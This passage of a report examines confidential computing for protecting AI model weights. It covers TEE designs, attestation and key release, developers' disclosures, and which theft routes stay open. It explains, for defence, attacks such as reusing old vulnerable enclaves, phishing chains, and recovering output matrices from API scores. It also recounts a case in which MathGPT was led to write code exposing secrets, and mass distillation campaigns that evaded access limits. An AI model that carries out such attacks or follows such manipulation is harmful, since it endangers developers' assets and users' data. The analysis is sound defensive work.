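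The second approach, bridging, is for accelerators without native support. The developer attaches the accelerator to a TEE on the processor and blocks all other software from using the accelerator. The hardware can enforce this, for example by allowing only the processor cores assigned to the TEE to communicate with the accelerator. Alternatively, the developer can treat an entire virtual machine as the TEE and place the accelerator inside it. This is simpler, but any flaw in the virtual machine's operating system might expose the weights.

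Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging "not airtight" because the weights travel from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. Some side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from indirect traces such as timing or power use, might therefore succeed. Hardware access controls can stop a hostile program from opening the connection, but they do not hide the signals on it from someone with a probe and physical access to the server.

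The accelerator also needs memory encryption, isolation and a way to disable debugging, which a chip without native support is likely to lack. Bridging may still be the best option available to a developer that serves its models on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

### Checking the program that receives the key

The KMS will give the data key to any program whose fingerprint its policy accepts, even one that leaks the weights. The developer therefore has to check both the source code and the finished image.

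Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone with a secret at stake read the source code. The model owner can then check whether the program could leak weights, and the cloud operator can check whether it could leak customers' data. If the code is public, users can check it too. For protecting weights, the developer's audit matters most, although outside readers may notice something it missed.

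Auditing the source code is not enough, because the computer runs a compiled version that may differ from it. An intruder who takes over the server that compiles the program could add an instruction to send the decrypted weights elsewhere. The source code would still look harmless, and the developer would unknowingly approve the intruder's program by adding the altered image's fingerprint to the policy.

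The most direct defence is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Two parties can then build the image separately and compare the results, so an intruder would have to compromise both builds in the same way to escape notice. The build typically compiles the program, puts it in a container and packages the container as an enclave image. Each stage has to be reproducible, because a single differing timestamp would change the fingerprint.

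If a reproducible build is not possible, engineers can use tools that compare the compiled program with its source code. They can also use an image from a third party that publishes evidence for it, if they verify that evidence. An independent check matters most when the cloud operator builds the image, because the developer would otherwise be trusting the company it wants to hide the weights from. A developer that builds its own image also benefits from a check, since a second build could expose tampering by an employee or an intruder.

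Much of an image is usually third-party software, including the operating system, Python and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs. The tools that assemble the image are another risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk whose speakers showed that the vendor's website served tools for building SGX enclaves over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with sufficient access to the network could have inserted malware into the tools.

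Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's system found 28 issues, eight of them severe, which shows how hard it is to get these details right. In one, the TEE loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken the TEE's fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used a setting in these files to load extra code without changing the attestation. In another, the fingerprint left out the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have used these tables to invent a device with permission to read the TEE's memory.

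Either flaw would expose weights as easily as messages. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits attributed the flaws to implementation rather than to TEEs themselves, but expected them to recur in other systems. It also reported that full reproducibility was still difficult for Meta.

Even an image that matches its source code may contain ordinary bugs, and an attacker who controls the host is well placed to exploit them. The TEE has to process files and network replies that pass through the host, and the attacker could alter any of them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that reads this data could let the attacker take control of the program inside the TEE. The attacker could then read the weights without breaking any of the hardware's protections.

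### Old versions that still have permission

When a developer fixes a serious bug in the program, it builds a new image and adds the new fingerprint to the KMS policy. If the developer forgets to remove the old fingerprint, an attacker who controls the host can start the old image in a genuine TEE and request the data key. The KMS releases the key because the chip is authentic and the old image is still on the approved list. The attacker can then use the known bug to take over the program and copy the weights.

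Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The term comes from the cloud company Akamai, whose researchers looked for a Windows enclave module with a valid signature and a known flaw, and found one associated with Microsoft's Edge browser. A valid signature identifies the signer but does not show that the code is still safe. A KMS that accepted every image with the developer's signature would therefore accept all the old ones too, unless its policy also set a minimum version or listed the withdrawn images.

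An outdated version of the chip's firmware can cause the same trouble. WhatsApp's system checked the firmware's version but relied on the number the firmware reported, so an attacker with an old, vulnerable version could have reported a newer one. Meta now checks the version against a certificate signed by AMD, which compromised firmware cannot forge. In the NIST draft, Bartock and colleagues describe key-release policies that can require a particular program version and up-to-date firmware, and can take revocations into account.

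While engineers replace a program on thousands of servers, they may want the KMS to accept both the old and new versions so that servers still running the old one can restart if they fail. But if the old version has a serious bug, it is safer for the KMS to stop accepting it at once, even if part of the service goes down.

Withdrawal doesn't help if the attacker already has the data key, because that key decrypts every copy of the file encrypted with it. The developer can re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but this doesn't protect copies the attacker has already saved.

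### What happens outside the inference service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers only inference, not training, fine-tuning on private data or research into a model's internal workings. It also omits the links between accelerators, but the one-terabyte model in the example would need many accelerators, and a real system would have to protect the traffic between them.

Training normally takes place outside a TEE, so a plaintext copy of the finished weights exists before the protocol begins. Pattern Labs and Anthropic briefly suggest two ways to deal with this problem. The developer can tighten security on the training servers and destroy the plaintext copy as soon as it has encrypted the weights. Or it can train the model inside a TEE and encrypt the weights there, so even its own staff never have direct access to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't explain how to build such a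 training system.

Existing tools could handle the final encryption in the second case. A program in a TEE can request a new data key from Amazon's KMS and, according to AWS, receives two encrypted copies. The TEE can decrypt one copy and use the key to encrypt the weights. The other copy is encrypted under the KMS's own key and can be stored with the weights file. The data key is then never in plaintext outside the TEE and the KMS, although Amazon's KMS would still not meet RAND's condition.

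Encrypting the weights in the inference system does not protect copies stored elsewhere. Insecure backups pose a risk, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention, and so do intermediate versions saved during training and copies that researchers make for experiments. A thief who finds one of these in plaintext on an ordinary server does not need to attack the KMS or the TEE.

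## What have frontier developers published, and what do they run?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly argued for using confidential computing to protect model weights, but neither mentions it in its published accounts of the protections it already uses. Several companies say they run AI services inside TEEs, mostly to hide users' prompts. Developers keep some of their defences secret and may be using confidential computing more than they disclose, but there is little public evidence that it protects the weights of any leading model today.

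### OpenAI: a proposal and a description

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) proposed six security measures, beginning with trusted computing for accelerators. OpenAI wanted each GPU to prove that it was genuine and unaltered, and weights to stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, so that an intruder who took over the server or its storage would find only ciphertext. Each GPU would also have its own cryptographic identity, so a developer could encrypt weights for a specific GPU or group of GPUs. A thief with the encrypted file, the approved program and another genuine GPU of the same type would still be unable to decrypt the weights.

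OpenAI also explained why weights are harder to guard than other valuable secrets. Organisations that verify websites' identities can keep their most important keys offline permanently and split them among several people, and cryptocurrency owners can also keep their keys offline. But model weights have to be on servers that customers can reach over the internet, and on research clusters where staff train new models. Existing security chips can guard a key on a connected computer, but they perform only a few simple operations, so they could not run a model.

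OpenAI was calling for research and investment. It described confidential computing on GPUs as nascent, noted that the CPU versions had had several vulnerabilities, and wrote that the GPU technology's success was "far from given".

A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described the clusters the company was using to train its models. They run on Microsoft's Azure cloud and use Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many servers. More than one person must approve a request to open storage that holds weights, and the permission expires. The storage is reachable only through private connections, and programs on the clusters can send data only to approved internet addresses. OpenAI introduced its list of protections for weights with the words "may include", so even this account does not establish exactly which protections are in place.

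These controls determine which people and programs can reach the weights, but they do not stop a server's operating system from reading weights already in its memory. One of them is gVisor, which OpenAI uses for some riskier tasks. Like a TEE, it puts a barrier between a program and the host, but it protects the host from the program rather than the reverse. OpenAI cited its accelerator proposal only under future controls, and its account covers research clusters, not the servers behind ChatGPT.

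Later statements show that OpenAI is working on trusted hardware, but not what it has deployed. OpenAI's undated job advert, *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, describes a team whose work includes "GPU confidential computation". The hire would deploy systems based on Intel's SGX, AMD's SEV and Amazon's equivalent, and help to design secure chips. In an undated note about its partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI lists "hardware-backed security" among its protections for models. That could mean TEEs or something as ordinary as physical login keys.

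OpenAI may soon be able to supply the hardware it asked for in 2024. It has designed an inference accelerator called Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom, and planned the first deployment for the end of 2026. A company that designs its own chip can build in attestation and a protected key store without persuading a supplier. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reported that OpenAI's head of hardware, Ho, has called for secure execution in both processors and accelerators. Like the 2024 request, that was a proposal, and it does not establish that Jalapeño has these features.

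OpenAI's recent announcements about confidential processing are more specific, but they concern customers' data. In November 2025, the company said it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages on users' devices so not even OpenAI could read them. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) noted that this might apply only to stored conversations, after OpenAI's servers had processed them in plaintext. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes a system that automatically checks customers' content for misuse. OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert but not the content, unless the customer shares it. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali discussed how confidential computing and attestation could support such checks. All of these measures could be in place while a company's model weights remained readable on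 the same servers.

### Anthropic: a design and ten controls

Anthropic has published a much more detailed design than OpenAI has, in a paper with Pattern Labs (now Irregular). Irregular presented the paper as the result of a research collaboration, and the paper does not describe the servers that run Claude.

Anthropic's security reports are a better guide to those servers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), published a month before the design, describes the measures Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's standard for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. The standard covers theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not by states that specifically target Anthropic or by insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

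The report mentions more than 100 new controls. Companies that host Claude must have equivalent protections, including code review by several people, audit logs, penetration tests and safeguards against insiders. These protections also include "integrity verification", which could involve attestation but does not have to. The report does not specify that hosts must run the model in a TEE.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls for weights. Network limits slow the transfer of data out of sensitive environments, so copying several terabytes of weights would take longer. A second employee must approve access to the weights. Cloud administrators must log in again every hour, and the systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials. Employees' devices can run only approved software, which resembles attestation but covers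 laptops rather than the servers that hold the model.

None of the ten controls is confidential computing. This fits the scope of ASL-3, since RAND first calls for it at the security level meant to withstand states. A security blogger's review of the next edition, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found the same ten controls, with caveats to six redacted. According to the review, Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-day attacks. So even if Anthropic uses TEEs somewhere, it does not believe they are enough to stop these attackers.

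Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety and security targets, includes a February 2026 list of possible "moonshot" security projects. One was a study of whether the company could fully adopt confidential computing at every stage of developing a model, including training and research, which the design with Pattern Labs leaves out. By April, Anthropic had chosen two other projects.

One project was a small prototype of Anthropic's work under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May, Anthropic doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and planned to run inference in isolated ones "in the near future". The other project, first called provable inference, checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. It could reveal that an attacker had altered or replaced the model, but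 it doesn't keep the weights secret.

The choice shows that Anthropic put isolation first. An isolated network, one of RAND's two options for SL5, protects weights without relying on an accelerator's memory encryption. Anthropic has not necessarily rejected confidential computing, since the archive contains no reason for the choice and the company could be pursuing the idea elsewhere.

Other work in 2026 followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for "platform security", because it was building its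 own data centres and running more software directly on machines without a cloud company's hypervisor. Platform security usually includes firmware and the boot process. Attestation also depends on both, but a company can improve them without using TEEs.

### Google, Meta and Cohere: systems in production

Apple, Google and Meta have all built services to hide users' requests and run them in production, according to the online essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. The essay also says, as a guess, that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building their own. Google's service, Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025 and handles requests to its Gemini models.

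Google Cloud also offers software for customers who run models in its confidential environments. The customer's program checks the server's attestation, then encrypts each prompt so that only that server can read it. This exchange does not control how the server obtained the model or who else has a copy. Google has a stronger reason to hide Gemini's weights when it installs the model on a customer's premises.

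Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses, has a product called Model Vault Encrypted. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that inference runs in a confidential virtual machine, such as one based on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. An Intel service checks the attestation, and the customer can see the result before sending any data.

Services like these give weights some protection as a by-product, because a host that cannot read prompts in the TEE's memory cannot read weights there either. But a server can pass every check a user makes even if it loaded its model from an unencrypted file, which an intruder could copy from storage without accessing the TEE. The program could even contain a function that sends the weights to the company's engineers. Privacy auditors might not object to this, since it would not necessarily violate the user's privacy.

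The company that runs a private AI service often built the model too, and it can keep other copies elsewhere. Google's Private AI Compute, for example, handles only some of the requests sent to Google's models. If the same model also runs on ordinary servers, a thief can target those instead of the confidential ones.

### Which accelerators support it

Nvidia has the longest record in confidential computing. Its chips have supported it since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and Blackwell added encrypted links between GPUs. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, would extend the protection to a whole rack, including the CPUs, the GPUs and the links between them.

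It is less certain whether Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium encrypt their memory. Jang found around the start of 2026 that neither has hardware memory encryption, but this may not hold for chips or features released since. Google and Amazon also design these chips largely for their own data centres, so they need not document every feature. Google runs Private AI Compute on TPUs. If those chips do not encrypt their memory, the service must depend on the surrounding system to prevent the host from accessing them.

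AMD makes both processors and accelerators, but SEV-SNP is a feature of the processors, so a service that advertises it may have no AMD accelerator, let alone a protected one. A buyer has to check each chip separately and confirm that the cloud company has switched the feature on.

### One model on several kinds of chip

Large developers rarely depend on one supplier of computing power. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave and Oracle among the company's sources. Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. In February 2026 it offered each of its main models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

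Each of these systems needs the complete weights, so a thief who copies the model from one type of server has all of it. The format may differ between chips because engineers adapt the weights to the hardware, but any working copy contains the model's abilities. Using a separate encryption key for each type of chip doesn't help, because every key decrypts the same model.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a developer uses three types of chip, and an attacker has a 30% chance of stealing the weights from an unprotected type but only a 2% chance with a protected one. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries all three has these chances of success:

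- with no type protected: 1 − 0.70³ = 66%
- with two types protected: 1 − (0.98² × 0.70) = 33%
- with all three protected: 1 − 0.98³ = 6%

Protecting two types of server halves the risk from this attacker. But an attacker with time for only one attempt would choose the unprotected type and still have a 30% chance of succeeding. A developer is therefore at most as well protected as its weakest type of server, and slightly less so if the attacker can try several types.

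Which server is weakest also depends on the attacker. A dishonest administrator at one cloud company may have no way into another company's machines. If the first company uses only protected chips, the developer gets their full benefit against that administrator, whatever the other companies use. A state's intelligence agency can compare all the companies and attack the weakest. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* similarly argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than its computing providers. According to the review of Anthropic's August report, the company expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because it is adding computing from providers with uneven security.

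A developer could run its most dangerous models only on protected chips and use unprotected chips for weaker models. It would lose capacity and perhaps customers. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 100,000 customers were building on Claude through Amazon's cloud, whose in-house chip is Trainium.

The developer would also have to classify models by their weights, not by product name. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 to invited organisations because of its hacking abilities, but the generally available Claude Fable 5 has the same weights, plus filters that block dangerous requests. The filters are separate programs, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

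### What an outsider can check

A user of a well-designed private AI service can check its attestation and, if the company has published the source code and a reproducible build, find out what the program does. Cohere's customers can rely on Intel's service for part of these checks.

No comparable check exists for weights, because customers take no part in the exchange between the TEE and the developer's key management service. If a developer published the attestations, the program and the rules for releasing keys, outsiders could confirm that one server had received its weights properly. But this would not show that every server works the same way, or that no plaintext copy exists in a backup or on a research cluster, because an attestation covers only the machine that produces it.

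Outsiders depend largely on what companies choose to disclose, and companies have good reasons to withhold some details. OpenAI does not reveal the details of how it detects intruders. Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full version with all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. An independent auditor with similar access could check much more than the public can. To establish that confidential computing protects a model, the auditor would need a list of every place that holds the model's weights, with the chip type and the key-release rules in force at each.

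## Which ways of stealing weights does it close?

Confidential computing mainly prevents theft through the parts of the server outside the TEE, namely the operating system, storage and administrators' accounts. It does much less to prevent attackers from exploiting bugs in the program that uses the weights, stealing copies kept elsewhere, or learning about the model from its answers as customers.

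RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights, or attack vectors, in nine categories. RAND included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to non-public cases. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. Eight of the vectors were probably feasible only for attackers at OC4 or OC5. RAND warned that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because an attacker needs only one complete route.

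### The nine categories

RAND recommended confidential computing but did not say which of the 38 vectors it stops, so the verdicts in this table are an interpretation based on the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. They assume a strict version of that design, in which the accelerator has its own TEE, the developer controls the KMS, and the hardware works as intended.

| Category (number of vectors) | Closes | Narrows | Leaves open |
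|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Reading weights from memory after taking over the host, because the hardware shuts out its operating system and hypervisor | Use of zero-days, because the attacker needs a flaw in the software inside the TEE | Bugs in the serving program, because it works with plaintext weights |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Reading weights with a server administrator's login, because the login does not give access to the key | Gaining further privileges, because few accounts lead to plaintext | Logins that control the key policy, code approval or other copies, because these can still expose the weights |
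| Undermining access control (4) | Bypassing storage permissions, because the file is still encrypted | Forging a user's identity, because the KMS also requires an attestation | Forged attestations and flaws in the KMS, because an impostor could obtain the key |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Accidentally public storage, because it holds only ciphertext | Emergency access to servers, because it no longer includes the TEE's memory | Plaintext backups and research copies, because they are outside the TEE |
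| AI-specific attacks (5) | Flaws in machine-learning tools on the host, because those tools never handle plaintext weights | Tampering with machine-learning software, because the developer can check the image before approving it | Extraction and distillation, because the model's answers have to leave the TEE |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Tapping the link between storage and the TEE, because it carries ciphertext | Entering an isolated network, because the intruder still needs the key | Side channels, because timing or power use may reveal a key |
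| Physical access (7) | Stealing a disk of encrypted weights, because the key is elsewhere | Probing a server's memory, because many chips encrypt it | Attacks on the chip itself, because it has to decrypt the weights |
| Supply chain (3) | Malicious host software, because it runs outside the TEE | Changes to approved code, because they alter its fingerprint | Tampered chips, firmware or approved libraries, because the TEE depends on them |
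| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing a host administrator to copy memory, because the administrator cannot read it | Recruiting insiders, because fewer of them can reach plaintext | Bribing people who control keys, code or training copies, because their access remains |

### What an intruder on the server loses

Confidential computing helps most clearly against an intruder who controls the host's operating system or hypervisor. Developers have to expect such intrusions occasionally. RAND reports prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, which an OC4 operation with a $10 million budget could afford. It also cites Google's Project Zero, which since 2014 has recorded an average of 30 zero-days a year that attackers were already using. The true number must be higher, since some go undetected.

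On an ordinary server, one flaw in the hypervisor may be enough to expose the weights. With a TEE, an intruder who exploits such a flaw can still stop the model, delete files or observe when the program uses memory, but cannot read the weights in memory.

Encrypted storage also makes some careless mistakes less damaging. In 2023, according to RAND, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with too many permissions. If a developer made the same mistake with encrypted weights, strangers could download the file but not use it, unless the data key was exposed too. Microsoft's exposed data did include keys and passwords. Ordinary encryption at rest provides much of this benefit, and confidential computing adds to it by keeping the key off the host, where an intruder could otherwise find it.

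Confidential computing also makes stolen passwords much less useful. In one of RAND's examples, attackers broke into a LastPass employee's home computer through media software that was more than two years out of date. They recorded the employee's password as it was typed and used it to reach sensitive company data. A similar attack on an administrator of inference servers would give the attacker control of the hosts, but getting the plaintext weights would also require control of the key policy or the signed code. Dishonest cloud staff face the same barrier if the cloud company does not run the KMS.

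Some accounts remain valuable targets. Experts told RAND that a few people, such as lawyers or operations engineers, may have "break glass" access for emergencies or legal requests. This access can include every relevant encryption key. If it extends to the KMS, an attacker who gains it can get around the TEE's protection.

The developer also has to switch the protections on. TEEs often have a debug mode for engineers, in which the host can monitor the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the weights can be decrypted in debug mode, they can probably be decrypted outside a TEE as well. The KMS must therefore withhold the key from any TEE in this mode.

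### One break-in, with and without a TEE

In one example, an attacker starts by phishing an engineer who helps run a developer's inference servers, tricking the engineer into revealing a login.

| Step | Ordinary server | Server with a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Phish the engineer | A fake login page captures the password and one-time code | Works in the same way |
| 2. Enter the cluster | The attacker logs in as the engineer and gains full control of a host | Works in the same way |
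| 3. Copy the memory | The copy contains the plaintext weights | Fails, because the host cannot read the TEE's memory |
| 4. Send the copy out | The attacker transfers the weights to another computer | The attacker has no usable weights to send |

The first step, phishing, is cheap. RAND cites a service that could overcome multifactor authentication and reportedly cost $400 a month. Physical security keys, which RAND lists at SL2, resist this kind of phishing and might have stopped the attack at this step. Confidential computing matters here because it still works after earlier defences have failed.

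After step 3 fails, the attacker still has the engineer's account and control of a host. The easiest next move may be to search for another copy of the weights, since an engineer who runs inference servers might also have access to a research cluster. The attacker could also try to phish someone who can edit the key policy or approve code. A more technical option is to attack the program inside the TEE by sending it malformed data from the host.

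All of these take extra time and give the developer more chances to notice the intruder. For example, the KMS can record requests that fail its checks and alert the security team. But if the research cluster holds an unprotected copy, the TEE may delay the theft by only a few hours.

### A bug inside the TEE

An attacker who takes over the approved program can read the weights without breaking the hardware's protections, so the amount of software inside the TEE matters.

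Serving a large model requires a lot of software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention the Linux kernel, the container system, and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. The TEE may also contain programs for looking up internet addresses, making encrypted connections and contacting the KMS. Each of these programs has to interpret data from outside, and a bug in the code that does this could give an attacker control.

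RAND gives several examples of flaws in software of this kind. ShellTorch let attackers run code through TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models. In December 2023, researchers disclosed a flaw with the same effect in Transformers, Hugging Face's popular library for language models. Four critical flaws in MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, followed in January 2024. A developer that keeps its software up to date should no longer have these particular bugs. But RAND expected such problems to continue, because companies were building AI software quickly and relying on unaudited code. It thought PyTorch, TensorFlow and Nvidia's CUDA software were unlikely to be secure, since they can have sprawling dependencies or be too flexible.

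An attacker may be able to reach a bug inside the TEE without breaking into the host, because customers' prompts, images and documents may all pass through parsers there. The model may also write and run code for the customer. RAND describes an attack on MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn questions into Python code. The attacker got the model to write code that gave access to the application's environment variables, settings that often contain passwords. A customer might try something similar against a model's weights if the developer ran such code in the same TEE. Running the code on a separate machine with no access to the weights is safer.

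Attackers can also introduce a flaw before the developer builds the program. In one case that RAND cites, someone replaced a component of a preliminary version of PyTorch with a malicious package that stole data from the computers it infected. A TEE image containing that package would pass attestation if the developer had approved the image. A reproducible build might not reveal the problem either, because two teams that downloaded the same malicious package would produce identical images, so someone would have to inspect the package itself.

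An attacker who has taken over the program still has to get the weights out. Developers can restrict the TEE to a list of approved outside services, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against making this list too permissive. In Amazon's system, a proxy on the host applies the list. The proxy can obstruct a malicious customer, but an intruder who controls the host can change it. Defending against that intruder requires a limit on outgoing data that the host cannot override.

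The most useful precaution is to put less software inside the TEE. If the aim is to hide only the weights, a separate server can read the customer's files and convert the prompt into a list of token numbers. The program in the TEE then needs to accept only numbers within a fixed range, which are much easier to check than an arbitrary document. This follows RAND's advice for SL3 that code with access to weights should have simple interfaces and as little outside software as possible. It is harder in a service that also hides prompts from the operator, because more of the processing must then happen inside a TEE.

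### Copies in other places

RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public use, and installations run by other organisations. Confidential inference can protect the weights in the last three, but training and research usually require plaintext weights, and both tend to produce extra copies.

Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, so that a long run can resume after a failure. A checkpoint saved near the end of training may be almost as capable as the finished model. RAND warned that a security team may not know about leftover checkpoints or researchers' temporary copies.

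Other industries have lost data in this way. In one of RAND's cases, attackers found Uber's user data in backups on a less secure system. In another, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB device containing confidential airport security plans in the street. Better protection for the main copy would not have prevented either loss.

RAND's priorities reflect this risk. RAND wants companies to move all weights to a small number of monitored systems at SL2, two levels before it introduces confidential computing. A developer that reverses this order may build an expensive TEE and still have an unencrypted copy of the weights on a forgotten research server.

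### Two known leaks

Both leaks of leading models that RAND cites came from copies the developers had given to other people. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and the weights soon appeared online. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its models.

A TEE on Meta's servers would not have prevented the leak, because the researchers downloaded the weights to their own machines. Meta could have let the researchers use the model only through a TEE, but they would have lost much of their freedom to examine and modify it. Mistral might have been able to prevent its leak if the customer only needed to run the model. It could have supplied encrypted weights that could be decrypted only in an approved TEE, so the customer's employee would have had no plaintext file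 to leak.

These cases provide little evidence about theft by states. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state could therefore have copied a model from a server's memory without any public sign.

### Recovering weights from answers

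Every answer a model gives depends on its weights and so reveals a little about them. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries and tries to calculate the weights from the answers. A TEE does not prevent this, because the attacker uses the service like any other customer.

RAND cites work that used ordinary access to OpenAI's API, the interface that customers' programs use, to recover the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models. An embedding matrix is a small part of a model that converts between tokens and the lists of numbers the model uses internally.

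The mathematics of the model's last step shows how such an attack can work. The model has a list of *h* internal numbers, **x**, and multiplies it by a matrix **W** that has one row for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary:

**z** = **Wx**

The result, **z**, contains a score for every possible next token. Its *V* entries all depend on the same *h* numbers, and *h* is usually much smaller than *V*. All possible score lists therefore lie in a space with at most *h* dimensions. An attacker who collects somewhat more than *h* varied score lists can identify this space with standard linear algebra. This gives the value of *h* and recovers **W**, except for an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

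Suppose a model with 2 trillion parameters has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and *h* is 10,000. **W** then contains 1 billion numbers, or 0.05% of the model. The method does not directly reveal the earlier layers, whose effects are mixed in **x**. The developer can make the attack harder by returning only the answer's text, without the scores.

Recovering the whole model from text would take an enormous number of answers. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits of information. An answer of 1,000 tokens can therefore carry about 16,600 bits. If the weights occupy one terabyte and no further compression is possible, the minimum number of answers is:

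8,000,000,000,000 / 16,600 ≈ 480 million

The real number would be far higher, because most words in an answer are fairly predictable and reveal little about any particular weight. The calculation also assumes that the attacker has a perfect method for recovering the weights from answers, and nobody has published one for a large language model.

Experts nevertheless disagreed about how feasible extraction was, giving RAND estimates from very easy to obviously impossible. They also did not know whether a thief could do anything useful with only some of the weights. At SL3, RAND recommended limiting the number of queries from each account. At SL5, it recommended that the model take a constant time to answer, so that response times could not reveal anything about its internal calculations.

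### Copying what the model can do

Distillation requires much less information than extraction, because the attacker copies the model's behaviour instead of its weights. They train their own model on the target model's answers to many prompts. Developers often legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors from distilling their models.

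In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would provide training material for a reasoning model. They also asked Claude to grade answers, so that the grades could guide another model's training. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers.

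The reported numbers grew quickly. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of another large campaign to extract Claude's responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網 reported a total of 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (*數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊*, 2026).

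In September, Anthropic published larger figures in a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reported nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The June and September figures for Alibaba can't be added because they cover overlapping periods.

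The June figures also show why a limit on each account is a weak defence. On average, each account had about 26 exchanges a day:

28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45 days) = 25.6

An ordinary customer could easily send that many messages, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of similar prompts. One network of resellers managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic closed one account, another took its place.

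These figures come from a company that competes with the accused developers and campaigns for export controls against China. The number of exchanges does not show how much they improved the resulting models. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September, which named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their AI development. Some of the advisory's details are questionable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

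The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, anyone can now download a model trained partly on that data, but they cannot download Claude itself.

A thief with Claude's weights could run an exact copy immediately. To distill Claude, Moonshot had to provide its own model, computing power and engineers, and could learn only from the answers it received. Distillation may miss abilities that the prompts did not test or that the developer's filters blocked. For example, someone who distilled Claude Fable 5 would learn mostly from its filtered answers, while someone who stole its weights would also have the restricted Mythos 5.

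Distillation also gives the developer a chance to intervene. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. MiniMax needed continued access to learn from new models, and Anthropic could try to cut that access off. NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive so that the answers are less useful for training. Neither measure works against someone who already has the weights.

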